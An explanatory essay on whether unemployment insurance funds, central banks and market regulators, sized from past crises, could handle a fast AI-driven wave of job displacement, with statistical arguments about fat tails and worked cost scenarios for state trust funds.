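# Whether crisis-response institutions sized for past volatility can handle shocks at AI speed

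## What does it mean to size an institution for past volatility?

Crisis-response institutions are the public funds, agencies and market bodies that act when many people lose their jobs at once or when financial markets fall sharply. They pay benefits, retrain workers, cut interest rates, make banks hold a cushion against losses, or halt trading. Their money and staff are limited, so planners have to decide in advance how much capacity each should have, usually based on how bad past crises were. Artificial intelligence (AI) may make the past a less reliable guide, because employers have begun to use it to replace workers, and both layoffs and market moves could come faster than any on record.

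Unemployment insurance pays people who lose a job part of their former wage for a limited time. In the United States, each state runs its own program, taxes employers to pay for it and keeps the proceeds in a trust fund, while federal grants cover most of the staff and computers. Retraining programs, which have limited budgets and places, pay for courses that prepare workers for another occupation when employers no longer need them in their old one. In a downturn, a central bank such as the Federal Reserve or the Bank of England cuts short-term interest rates so that households and firms borrow and spend more. It also lends to banks that run short of cash. Bank supervisors, which in the United States include the Federal Reserve, require banks to fund themselves partly with capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. Market regulators write the rules for exchanges, including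 rules that pause trading after a steep fall, and oversee clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and complete the trade if one of them defaults.

### The design event and the look-back window

No levee can hold back every possible flood, so engineers choose one flood, called the design event, and build the levee to withstand it. The US Army Corps of Engineers plans its defenses on the Mississippi around a hypothetical flood that combines three real storms. It starts with the rains of January 1937, enlarged by 10 percent, followed three days later by those of January 1950, and three days after that by those of February 1938.

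Financial planners do much the same. To judge whether a state's unemployment fund is big enough, the Department of Labor compares its reserves with the average cost of the three most expensive years in the last twenty. The ratio is called the Average High Cost Multiple. The Federal Reserve tests large banks against a hypothetical recession. In its *2025 Stress Test Scenarios* (2025), unemployment rises 5.9 percentage points to a peak of 10 percent.

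The look-back window is the span of past years that supplies the data. It is twenty years for the unemployment funds, but it can be much shorter. Washington state law bases one part of employers' tax rates on the past four fiscal years, according to the state Employment Security Department's *March 2026 Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Forecast* (2026). A short window tracks current conditions but may contain no disaster, while a long one contains more disasters, some of them from a time when the economy was very different.

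The choice of historical period can matter more than any later refinement. Before the 2008 crisis, British regulators required banks to simulate a shock of the kind that comes once in 25 years. In *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (2009), Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, compared two estimates of such a shock. In the 25 years before 2007, the worst growth figure was a fall in output of 1.4 percent. Over the full historical record, the average once-in-25-years figure was a fall of 3.8 percent. Haldane blamed "disaster myopia", the tendency to give less and less weight to a bad event as it recedes, until people treat its probability as zero.

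Even when the window is long, a single event can change the estimate of how large a shock to prepare for. *Possible pitfalls of a 1-in-X approach to financial stability* (Brinley Codd and Gimber, 2020) examines the 109 fatal terrorist attacks in the United States in the 31 years to August 2001. A planner using the 95th percentile, the level that only one attack in twenty exceeds, would have prepared for an attack that killed three people. Including September 2001 raises the 95th percentile to 13 deaths, still a tiny fraction of the number who died that month.

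### Twenty-five standard deviations

Planners often express the severity of a shock in standard deviations, a standard deviation being a measure of how far a quantity usually strays from its average. If the quantity follows the bell curve (the normal distribution), about two-thirds of observations fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95 percent within two. Beyond that the odds collapse. For large k, the chance of landing k or more standard deviations above the average is roughly

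p ≈ e^(−k²/2) / (k√(2π))

and since k is squared in the exponent, each further step costs far more than the one before. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, worked out how often a daily loss of each size should occur, at 250 trading days a year.

| Standard deviations | Expected frequency under a bell curve |
|---|---|
| 2 | one day in 44 |
| 3 | one day in about 3 years |
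| 5 | one day in about 13,900 years |
| 7 | one day in about 3.1 billion years |
| 25 | one day in about 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |

In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, explained heavy losses at one of the bank's hedge funds by saying that it had met "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Some commentators took this to mean an event that comes once in 100,000 years, which Dowd and his coauthors noted is wrong by 130 decimal places. Haldane's simpler explanation was that "the model was wrong". The economist John Kay, more charitably, wrote that Viniar must have known the statement was impossible if taken literally, and meant that prices had moved much further than anything his risk managers had seen before.

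The number was probably inflated. *WARNING*, a 2010 paper on the use of physics-style models in finance, estimated that a typical loss among similar funds that month was seven standard deviations. The paper calculated that even a loss of that size should happen only once in 6.4 billion years, longer than the Earth has existed.

Market prices have fat tails, meaning that extreme events are much more frequent than the bell curve implies. The Bank of England's *Tails of the unexpected*, by Haldane and his colleague Benjamin Nelson, reports the same of national output. A move of many standard deviations is therefore better read as evidence against the bell curve than as bad luck, and *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) shows how strong that evidence is. Its example is the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which collapsed in 1998 after what two of its partners called a ten-standard-deviation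 event. Suppose the only possibilities are the bell curve, under which such a move has a chance of about 1 in 10²³, and a certain fat-tailed curve of the same scale, under which the chance is 1 in 203. The move is then some 10²⁰ times more likely under the fat-tailed curve, so even someone who had put the odds at ten billion to one for the bell curve should reject it after seeing one such move.

Dowd and colleagues had rejected fat tails as a defense for the banks, arguing that a 25-standard-deviation day would still never happen even if it were 10¹⁰⁰ times more likely. That is right for tails slightly fatter than the bell curve's, but not for the curve in the Long-Term Capital example, under which a move of 25 units has a chance of about 1 in 1,250, or once in five years of trading. That curve has no finite standard deviation. The standard deviation calculated from a sample keeps rising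 as rare, huge observations arrive, so the number of standard deviations in a move depends mostly on the sample used.

*Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) shows how little past data can establish about the probability of extreme losses. The paper fitted a bell curve to 2,013 daily returns of the Dow Jones share index. The curve put the probability of a one-day fall of more than 10 percent at about 1.5 in 10¹⁷, although the data included a fall of 13.84 percent. The paper's alternative is an upper limit on the probability that does not depend on a chosen curve. For a 20 percent fall, this method could establish only that one should occur no more than about once every 11.6 years.

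### The same sum for unemployment claims

The best-documented case in the labor market is the weekly count of initial claims. An initial claim, as FRED's *Initial Claims (ICSA)* (2026) defines it, is a filing by an unemployed person who has left an employer and wants to know whether he or she qualifies for benefits. Eulerpool's *United States Initial Jobless Claims*, a copy of the official series, gives monthly averages of the weekly figures. From February 1967 to December 2019 their mean is about 351,000 and their standard deviation about 88,000. (Averaging by month smooths out some noise, so the true weekly figure would be slightly higher.)

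Weekly claims visibly had a fat tail well before the pandemic, with extreme values more common than a bell curve predicts. The record before 2020 was 695,000, in October 1982, which is 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. Under a bell curve, a week that high should happen about once in 400 years, but the series was then under 16 years old. Claims averaged more than 625,000 a week in six of the months in the period, while a bell curve would predict fewer than one such month.

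Then, in March 2020, governments closed much of the economy. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2020) put claims for the week ending March 28 at 6,867,000. Later revisions lowered the figures and put the peak at 6.14 million, in the week ending April 4, which is still 66 standard deviations above the mean. Under the bell curve, the chance of a week that high is less than 1 in 10⁹⁰⁰, and only about 7 × 10¹¹ weeks have passed since the Big Bang. Under the fat-tailed curve from the hedge-fund example, such a week would come about once in 8,700 weeks, or some 170 years. Nobody has shown that claims follow the fat-tailed curve, but the comparison shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of curve.

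The number of standard deviations also depends on the window. Measured against 2015–2019 only, when claims were low and stable, the same peak is about 230 standard deviations from the mean. The consultancy RSM used 2013–2020 in *For states struggling with coronavirus, stimulus package is likely not enough* and got 267 for the week ending March 21, before the peak. Adding the twelve months of 2020 to the 53-year window raises the standard deviation from 88,000 to about 230,000 and reduces the peak to 25 standard deviations, coincidentally the same figure Viniar gave.

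Whatever curve or window is chosen, the process that generates claims may change. These calculations all treat each week's claims as an independent draw from one fixed distribution. But a bad month for claims usually follows another bad month, and in 2020 claims came from public-health orders, a cause with no counterpart in the earlier data. Sometimes relying on the model changes the process. Brinley Codd and Gimber describe how, in the 1980s, investors trusted a pricing formula to protect them and set their systems to sell automatically as prices fell. Their selling pushed prices down further, which triggered more selling, and on October 19, 1987 the Dow lost 22.6 percent. AI may also change the process that generates unemployment claims. The unemployment funds' twenty-year window includes two US recessions, and in neither could employers give the work of the people they laid off to a language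 model.

### Why nobody prepares for everything

This doesn't mean every fund should prepare for a shock of 66 standard deviations. Reserves and spare staff cost money every year, even when nobody needs them. Suppose a dollar in a state's fund costs employers three cents a year more than it earns in interest. Holding that dollar for a recession that comes once in 25 years makes sense if having it immediately, rather than months later, is worth at least 75 cents. For a shock that comes once in 170 years, the benefit would have to exceed five dollars. A planner who knew the right odds might reasonably decide not to hold reserves for such a shock, but one who relied on the bell curve would think it too unlikely to consider.

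Relying on a backstop, a larger institution's promise to lend or pay when a smaller one runs out of money, is often cheaper than holding large reserves. A national government can raise in a week what a state would need decades to save, but trained claims examiners are harder to borrow than money.

Political pressure also favors smaller institutions, probably even smaller than the arithmetic does, because the savings are visible each year and the risk is not. Wisconsin employers saved $50.5 million in unemployment taxes in 2025, according to a state estimate published by WisPolitics. The fund's balance is at a record high but still below the federally recommended level, according to the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development (2026). The department also expects its federal grant for running the program to be $0.9 million smaller in fiscal 2026 than the one for 2004, before adjusting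 for inflation. Budgets are also based on expected conditions. The U.S. Department of Labor based its fiscal 2027 projections for unemployment insurance on average unemployment of 3.7 percent.

### How capacity runs out

A single number for severity also hides differences that matter to the people running these institutions. A shock has a size (how many jobs or dollars it takes), a speed (how many per week) and a duration. AIER, an economic research institute, compared the 8.8 million jobs that the United States lost over 25 months around 2008–09 with the 30.3 million claims filed in six weeks of 2020. This comparison understates the earlier recession, because the first figure is net of new hiring and the second is not. The Eulerpool averages imply roughly 52 million initial claims during 2008 and 2009, more than in those six weeks of 2020. The 2020 shock was much faster, at about 5 million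 claims a week against half a million. The earlier slump lasted longer, with claims averaging above 450,000 a week for 25 straight months from September 2008, compared with 15 months from March 2020.

The total cost of unemployment benefits is the number of people out of work, times the weekly payment, times the number of weeks they stay out of work. A long recession can therefore empty a fund that could have covered a short, severe one.

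A fast shock first strains throughput, the number of cases a system can process in a given time. If an office can decide half a million claims a week but receives 5 million a week for six weeks, it ends up with 27 million people waiting. It then needs another year to reach the last of them, even if nobody else applies and the fund is full. Money that arrives late does little to reduce this backlog. Evermore (2026) writes in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* that the extra $1 billion Congress gave the states for administration in early 2020 was too little and came too late.

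Capacity can also fail because the decision to use it is too slow. A $600 weekly supplement to unemployment benefits lapsed in July 2020. According to Evermore, a stopgap ran out of funds on September 5, when fewer than half the states had it working, and the president did not sign a proper replacement until December 27. The federal government could borrow the money throughout those months, but it lacked agreement. In markets, the same problem arises over minutes, and prices may have stopped falling before a regulator can convene the meeting required to halt trading.

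Finally, the tool may not fit the problem, no matter how much of it is available. Lower interest rates help when firms have cut jobs because customers stopped spending. They help much less with structural unemployment, which comes from a mismatch between workers and the available jobs. Retraining is meant to fix that mismatch, but it requires vacancies to train for. Evermore cites the researcher Molly Kinder's argument that policy has to create jobs people want as well as retrain workers for existing jobs.

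## How large and how fast could an AI shock be?

By late 2026, AI had not caused a rise in US unemployment large enough to see in the national figures. The rate was 4.0 percent in November, and employers were laying off very few people but also hiring few (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, though analysts had expected them to grow by about 90,000. The unemployment rate fell anyway because the labor force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one, shrank by about 178,000 people. Over the previous year it had lost 1 million.

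Economists disagree about what these numbers mean. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everyone who wants a job has one and firms have run out of people to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak". The wage data fit Long's reading better. Employers competing for scarce workers should be raising pay quickly, but hourly pay rose only 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent.

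New claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 in the last week of November, the fewest since May 1969 (ABC News, *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969*, 2026). The workforce was then less than half its present size. Thanksgiving makes that week's figure unreliable, but the four-week average was also low, at 194,000. That average has mostly stayed between 200,000 and 240,000 since the start of 2022 (chart in Brown, *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low*, 2026), so 210,000 is a fair figure for an ordinary week.

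### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and tracks the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71 percent from October (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). They announced 692,510 in the first eleven months of the year, down 41 percent from the same period a year earlier.

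Within that smaller total, AI accounts for a growing share. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Challenger figures, reports that employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI from January to November, 21 percent of all cuts and 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025. The monthly numbers vary widely. November's 20,992 was more than 16 times October's figure, and in May CME Group (2026) listed AI as the leading reason, with 38,579 cuts. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that consumer-products makers and insurers were now citing AI, "not just technology companies".

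The year's AI-attributed cuts come to about 3,000 a week, or only 1.5 percent of new U.S. unemployment claims. Even ten times as many would fit within the range over which weekly claims have varied since 2022. The stable national figures therefore rule out a large wave of AI layoffs, but not a small one that is growing.

The count could be too high or too low. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, since automation sounds better to investors than weak sales. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported in October that the labor data did not support employers' explanations. CME Group also warns that the count mixes near-term layoffs with later ones. Procter & Gamble, for example, announced in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. But the count misses cuts at the many small firms that announce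 nothing, and at firms that shrink by not replacing people who leave.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of harm comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses data from the payroll company ADP to follow workers in occupations whose work AI can partly do, such as software development and customer service. Employment of early-career workers in these occupations fell relative to both beginners in occupations that AI affects less and longer-serving staff in the same occupation, according to a summary by Federal Reserve governor Barr (*What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, 2026). In the paper's August 2025 version, the relative decline for workers aged 22 to 25 was 13 percent.

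Together, the two comparisons rule out some explanations that don't involve AI. If customer service as a whole were in a slump, older staff would suffer too, and if employers had become less willing to hire young people in general, trainee nurses would also be short of work. Barr adds that another study, using résumés and job postings, reached a similar conclusion.

Critics note that ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly and technology companies were starting to reverse their pandemic hiring spree. Firms that cut back usually stop recruiting juniors first. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors answer that the decline remains when they compare workers within the same firm and when they leave out technology companies. These checks weaken the objection, though interest rates may still affect some occupations within a firm more than others.

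Studies of the whole workforce have found much smaller effects. In October 2025 the Yale Budget Lab, working with the Brookings Institution, found no discernible disruption in the mix of US occupations in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of AI use to Danish administrative records and found effects on earnings and hours close to zero. Barr cites another paper in which AI replaces labor in particular tasks but total employment hardly changes, because workers move to other tasks and firms expand elsewhere.

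The two sets of findings are compatible because workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so a 13 percent fall among them would barely move the national rate. In February 2026, Barr judged that AI had not yet had a substantial effect on aggregate employment or unemployment but might be starting to hurt some groups, especially people at the start of their careers. The November figures give no reason to change that judgment about the aggregate effects.

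### Forecasts from 10 percent unemployment to very little

The starkest of the well-known warnings came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Unemployment was 4.2 percent at the time and is slightly lower now, but the five years run until 2030.

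Barr, who has preferred scenarios to predictions, described two in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Barr, May 2025). In the first, progress is incremental. AI takes over some tasks within most occupations, and workers have time to see which skills will be in demand. In the second, AI transforms the economy and takes over a broad range of existing jobs. Some jobs would survive even then, at least for a while: plumbers because their work needs dexterity, therapists because patients may want a human, and judges because the law is likely to require one.

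By February 2026 Barr had outlined three scenarios for AI. In the first, gradual adoption brings strong productivity growth without widespread joblessness. In the second, rapid adoption brings a "jobless boom", in which the economy becomes far more productive but layoffs soar and many people eventually leave the labor force. In the third, AI stops improving or funding to build it runs out, and the main danger is to the investors and lenders who paid for the data centers rather than to workers. Barr thought the evidence so far fitted gradual adoption best, but did not rule out the others.

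The same month, Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo dated June 2028. In it, US unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 percent from its October 2026 peak. Companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI, while the people they laid off spend less, which pushes other companies to cut costs in the same way. Whether AI could depress demand like this matters most for central banks. Unemployment would have to rise about six points from today's 4.0 percent in a year and a half. That is much like the hypothetical recession in the Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test, so the scenario is unusual for its cause rather than its size.

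Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied that job postings for software engineers were rising. It also argued that replacing office workers on this scale would push up the price of computing power, and that firms would stop once AI cost more than the workers it replaced. The job postings are only a snapshot of one occupation. The price of computing power would limit how fast firms could replace workers, but less so if each task needs less computing power every year.

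Longer-range forecasts are less alarming. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record in forecasting contests) answered 2047. But AI could displace millions of workers while still underperforming the best people in dozens of professions, so these dates don't predict when a labor-market shock would begin.

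### Deriving the slow and fast cases

To test an institution, a planner needs a number of people per week, which neither Barr's scenarios nor Amodei's warning provides. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) offers a way to get one. It assumes that AI eventually automates 35 percent of labor tasks and examines how the cost to workers depends on how long this takes.

New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, fastest around the middle, and slowly again as the last users come in. If *a* is the share of the eventual automation that has already happened, and κ is the speed of adoption, then

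yearly change in a = κ × a × (1 − a)

The product a × (1 − a) is largest when a is one half, where it equals one quarter. Since the whole process displaces 35 percent of the workforce, displacement peaks at

0.35 × κ / 4 of the workforce per year

The slow case, with a speed of 0.30, gives 2.6 percent, and the fast case, with a speed of 1, gives 8.75 percent. Converting these percentages to numbers of people requires the size of the labor force. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) lists 6.9 million unemployed in November, which at an unemployment rate of 4.0 percent implies a labor force of about 170 million.

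| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (κ) | 0.30 | 1 |
| Time from 10 to 90 percent of eventual adoption | 14.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Peak displacement per year | 2.6% of workforce | 8.75% of workforce |
| Peak displacement per week | 86,000 | 286,000 |
| The same, plus 210,000 ordinary claims | 296,000 | 496,000 |
| Workers displaced between 10 and 90 percent | 48 million | 48 million |

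The number of workers displaced is the same in both cases, and only the speed differs. Levy Yeyati argues that speed alone can do damage when retraining places are limited.

The 35 percent is a scenario, not an estimate. Levy Yeyati also tries 25 and 45 percent, which would put the fast case's weekly peak at 204,000 or 368,000. The model's conversion of tasks into people is more questionable. It treats automating a third of all tasks as equivalent to displacing a third of all workers, but a firm that automates a third of an accountant's tasks may keep the accountant and give them different work, as in the study that Barr cites. Both cases are too severe to the extent that firms do this, though they would be too mild if AI could eventually do much more than 45 percent of the work.

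### How the cases compare with past claims

Neither case would set a record for weekly claims. In the fast case, AI displacement and ordinary claims together peak at 496,000 a week, compared with 695,000 in October 1982 and 6.14 million, about twelve times as many, in April 2020. The 1982 workforce was also smaller, at about 110 million people, so a week with the same share of workers filing would bring nearly 1.1 million claims today. The combined total would reach 695,000 only at a speed of about 1.7, which means going from 10 to 90 percent of eventual adoption in a little over two and a half years.

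These sums assume that every displaced worker files a claim, but many don't. In the Labor Department's survey of employers, layoffs and discharges usually total about 1.7 million a month, roughly twice the number of new claims. The slow case at its peak would add 370,000 a month to that total, an increase of about a fifth, and the fast case 1.24 million, an increase of nearly three quarters.

The fast case resembles the years around 2009, when claims stayed above 450,000 a week for 25 straight months, more closely than it resembles 1982 or 2020. In the fast case, claims would stay above that level for about 20 months and above the 1967–2019 average of 351,000 for about three and a half years. In the slow case, claims would never reach that average, but displacement would run at more than half its peak rate for almost twelve years, longer than any US recession has lasted.

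The bigger difference is that jobs lost to AI do not come back. After a recession, employers start hiring again, often for the same kind of work. Many of the people who filed unemployment claims in the spring of 2020 were waiting for the restaurant or shop where they worked to reopen. A worker displaced by AI has to look for a different job, while thousands more from the same occupation join the search every week. Single industries in the United States have shrunk for good, but there is no record of this happening across so much of the economy at once.

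For the same reason, weekly claims are a poor guide to how high unemployment would go. The number of people out of work is roughly the number who lose jobs each week times the number of weeks they take to find another. If job losses in the fast case stayed near their peak and displaced workers took six months to find work, unemployment would rise by 7.4 million people, or 4.4 percentage points. If they took a year, it would rise by almost 9 points.

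This makes Amodei's and Citrini's numbers look less outlandish. At its peak, the fast case would raise unemployment from 4 percent to 10 percent if the average displaced worker took about eight months to find a job, and to 20 percent if it took about 22 months. The slow case could raise it to 10 percent only if displaced workers were out of work for more than two years on average. The official rate might not show the full increase, because it falls when people give up looking for work, as it did in November 2026.

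### Which speed is more likely?

One reason to expect slow adoption is that most firms have done little with AI so far. Barr reports that in a December 2025 Census Bureau survey, 17 percent of US businesses said they used AI, as did about 30 percent of those with more than 250 employees. A McKinsey survey of mostly large firms found that 88 percent used AI somewhere, but most of those were still experimenting or running pilots. To get more out of AI, firms have to retrain staff and redesign work, which costs money before it saves any. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to change the building's layout as well as its power source. Shortages of electricity or capital could slow AI further, and the law will require a human in some occupations even if AI can do the work.

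There are also good reasons to expect AI to spread quickly. Most office workers already have the computer and internet connection it requires, so firms don't have to put up new buildings first. According to Barr, generative AI (the kind that produces text, images and code) spread through workplaces about as fast as computers did after the IBM PC came out. AI can also do part of the installation work. When the Federal Reserve used it on a project to update hundreds of databases, the work took half the usual time. Established firms that adopt AI slowly may also lose customers to start-ups that never hired staff for the work AI can do.

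The available numbers allow a rough check of these speeds. In McKinsey's survey, the share of firms using generative AI rose from 33 percent in 2023 to 79 percent in 2025. On an S-curve, that is a speed of about 1, as in the fast case. Early on such a curve, displacement should grow by about 170 percent a year at a speed of 1 and by 35 percent at a speed of 0.30. The job cuts that employers attributed to AI grew by 160 percent.

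Both signs are weak. Trying AI in one department is far from automating a third of the firm's work, and the growth in AI-attributed cuts may partly reflect a fashion for mentioning AI. Still, they make it hard to dismiss the fast case as extreme. Even at that speed, the peak would not come until around 2032 if the announced cuts were a complete count of displacement, or around 2030 if the true number were ten times as high.

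### The sudden case and the hiring slump

If AI adoption follows an S-curve, it can't plausibly produce the sudden case, in which millions of people lose their jobs within a few weeks. To match the worst week of 2020, AI would have to go from 10 to 90 percent of eventual adoption in about eleven weeks, and no large firm could reorganize that quickly, let alone all of them.

Something else would have to stop many employers at once, as public-health orders did in 2020. If firms come to depend on a few AI providers, a long outage, a successful cyberattack, or a government order to switch off a dangerous AI system could shut many of them down together.

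A financial crash is easier to imagine. Barr mentions an estimate that AI investment will require $1 trillion of new debt over five years, and notes that railroad bankruptcies weakened American banks before the panic of 1893. But job losses from a crash usually build over months. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, weekly unemployment claims took half a year to peak, at under 700,000. A crash in AI investment would probably follow that pattern more closely than the sudden surge of 2020. The sudden case is therefore the least likely of the four to come from AI, though it is the hardest test of how quickly an office can process claims.

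Ordinary hiring decisions could cause the hiring slump. US employers take on a little over 5 million people each month, many of them to replace workers who have quit or retired. Employers could eliminate as many jobs as the slow case does at its peak by leaving one in fourteen of those positions unfilled, without laying anyone off. They might do this because AI already handles the tasks they used to give to beginners, or because they expect that it soon will and don't want to hire someone they may have to dismiss. Barr cites a New York Fed survey in which some firms using AI had already reduced their hiring plans, although many more intended to retrain their existing staff.

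Of the four cases, this one looks most like the United States in late 2026, with very low unemployment claims, weak hiring and a relative decline in jobs for young workers in exposed occupations. AI may explain only a small part of this pattern. ABC News attributes the weak hiring of 2025 to high interest rates and unpredictable trade policy, and Blumenfeld reports that employers' announced hiring plans for 2026 were up 36 percent. A hiring slump, whatever its cause, largely bypasses unemployment insurance because a graduate who has never had a job usually can't file a claim.

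## Would unemployment insurance have enough money?

Most American workers who lose a job to AI would turn first to their state's unemployment insurance program, which can pay benefits only from its trust fund or with borrowed money.

### How states raise the money

Employers pay tax into the fund only on the first part of each employee's annual wages, known as the taxable wage base. The federal minimum for this base has been $7,000 since 1983. *Back to the base-ics* (Raderman 2026), a study for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, reports that the median state taxed the first $14,000 in 2025. Arkansas, California, Florida and Tennessee tax only the minimum, while eleven states tax more than $40,000. An employer's tax rate depends on how often its former workers claim benefits, so taxes go up after a wave of layoffs.

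In good years, states try to collect more than they spend. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Outlook* projects $44.6 billion in state taxes and $40.9 billion in regular benefits for fiscal 2026. Saving is hard when a state taxes only a small part of each worker's wages. California has charged employers its highest tax rate schedule for two decades, but its fund still ran out in both recessions of that period.

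A state with an empty fund can borrow from a federal account, at about 3 percent interest in 2026. If it still owes money on the second January 1 after borrowing, it has until November 10 of that year to repay in full. Otherwise, the federal government raises the federal unemployment tax on every employer in the state. The tax is normally 0.6 percent of the first $7,000 of each worker's annual wages, or $42 per worker, and it rises by at least $21 for each further year of debt. California's employers owed $126 per worker for 2025. An additional penalty for long-standing debts could raise this to $413 for 2026.

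### Working out the Average High Cost Multiple

The Average High Cost Multiple compares a fund's reserves with its three most expensive years. The Department of Labor measures both as a share of wages, because a state's payroll grows over time:

Average High Cost Multiple = (fund balance ÷ total wages) ÷ (average of the three highest yearly ratios of benefits to wages)

Washington state's unemployment trust fund had $3.72 billion at the start of 2026, or 1.30 percent of the state's annual wages, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *State Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Solvency Report 2026*. Benefits in the state's three most expensive years averaged 2.16 percent of wages, so its multiple is 1.30 ÷ 2.16 = 0.60. Washington could therefore pay benefits at that rate for about seven months without collecting any more tax. Texas, with a multiple of 0.04, could pay for about two weeks.

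The look-back window covers the past twenty years or a period that includes three recessions, whichever is longer. The past twenty years include only two recessions, so the window currently goes back to the recession of 2001.

For 2020, the formula counts only the costs that fell on the states: regular benefits and the states' share of Extended Benefits, a program that adds weeks of benefits when unemployment is high. In fiscal 2020 and 2021, regular benefits came to $187 billion. Over the same two years, the federal government spent about $658 billion on three temporary programs, which provided weekly supplements, extra weeks, and benefits for the self-employed and others who don't normally qualify. The formula therefore leaves out more than three quarters of what the country spent on jobless workers. That is reasonable for judging a state fund, since states didn't have to pay for those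 programs. But a multiple of 1.0 doesn't mean that a state could handle another 2020 without federal help.

Meeting the standard does not even guarantee that a state can pay regular benefits without borrowing. Georgia, Hawaii, Louisiana, Nevada, New Mexico and Virginia met it in 2019 but later took federal loans. The standard covers one year of benefits at the average cost of three bad years, and 2020 was worse than that average in many states.

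### Where the funds stand

On January 1, 2026, 18 of the 53 funds (those of the states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands) met the standard, down from 31 at the start of 2020. The 53 funds together held $75.3 billion. Two borrowers owed the federal government $21.4 billion, and California owed all but $20 million of that. Federal loans since the start of 2020 total $111.5 billion, though the amount outstanding peaked at $54.7 billion in April 2021. Many states used pandemic relief money from Congress to repay their loans or avoid borrowing more.

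The $75.3 billion makes the system look stronger than it is, because one state can't spend another's reserves. Oregon has nearly $7 billion, more than California, Texas, New York, Pennsylvania and Illinois combined.

The department doesn't publish a national total for the cost of a bad year, but its state figures can be used to estimate one. Dividing each state's balance by its multiple gives the cost of its average bad year at today's wages. California's fund is nearly empty, so its cost has to be estimated from its wages instead. The state costs add up to roughly $155 billion, about twice what the funds hold.

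### What a laid-off worker can collect

State rules limit how much each worker can cost the fund. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop at 12, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. States also cap the weekly payment, from $235 in Mississippi to $1,152 in Washington (NELP's *UI benefits have not kept up with the rise in unemployment*). In the year to July 2026, the average payment was $492 a week and the average recipient collected for 15.9 weeks, according to Department of Labor figures. About 36 percent of recipients used up their benefits.

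Most unemployed people do not receive unemployment benefits. About 1.87 million people were claiming them in mid-July 2026, or 27 percent of the 6.9 million who were unemployed in November. Some of the others had quit, had just started looking for a first job, or had used up their weeks of benefits. But many never apply. Equitable Growth cites a 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics finding that almost 75 percent of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied, with confusing rules and complicated applications among the reasons.

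### What the slow and fast cases would cost

The yearly cost of benefits for workers displaced by AI is

displaced workers × share who collect × weekly benefit × weeks collected

At their peaks, the slow case displaces about 4.5 million workers a year and the fast case about 14.9 million. All the estimates below use today's average weekly benefit, $492. Office workers would often qualify for more, although state caps limit the difference.

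The share who collect is much harder to estimate. Employers lay off or discharge about 20.4 million people a year, and the department expects 5.8 million people, or 28 percent of that number, to receive a first payment in fiscal 2026. The share would probably be higher among workers displaced by AI. Many ordinary layoffs end short-lived jobs or affect people who quickly find new ones, while AI would also displace people with years of steady earnings. These workers might also take longer to find new jobs, because the work they know is disappearing. The middle estimate therefore assumes that half of the workers displaced by AI collect benefits, for 26 weeks each.

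| Added cost in the peak year | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| 28% collect for 15.9 weeks, as now | $10 billion | $33 billion |
| 50% collect for 26 weeks | $29 billion | $95 billion |
| Everyone collects for 26 weeks | $57 billion | $190 billion |

These amounts come on top of the about $41 billion that states already pay. The estimates leave out further layoffs at businesses that lose customers when displaced workers spend less. However, the method slightly overestimates ordinary claims, giving $45 billion for fiscal 2026 when the department projects $41 billion.

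On the middle estimate, total benefits in the fast case of AI displacement would reach about $136 billion in the peak year, less than the $155 billion that the states' own standard is meant to cover. But the funds hold only half of what the standard requires, and the fast case lasts several years. At the peak rate, the added cost would use up all the reserves in about ten months. Texas would run out within weeks if it had its share of the displaced workers.

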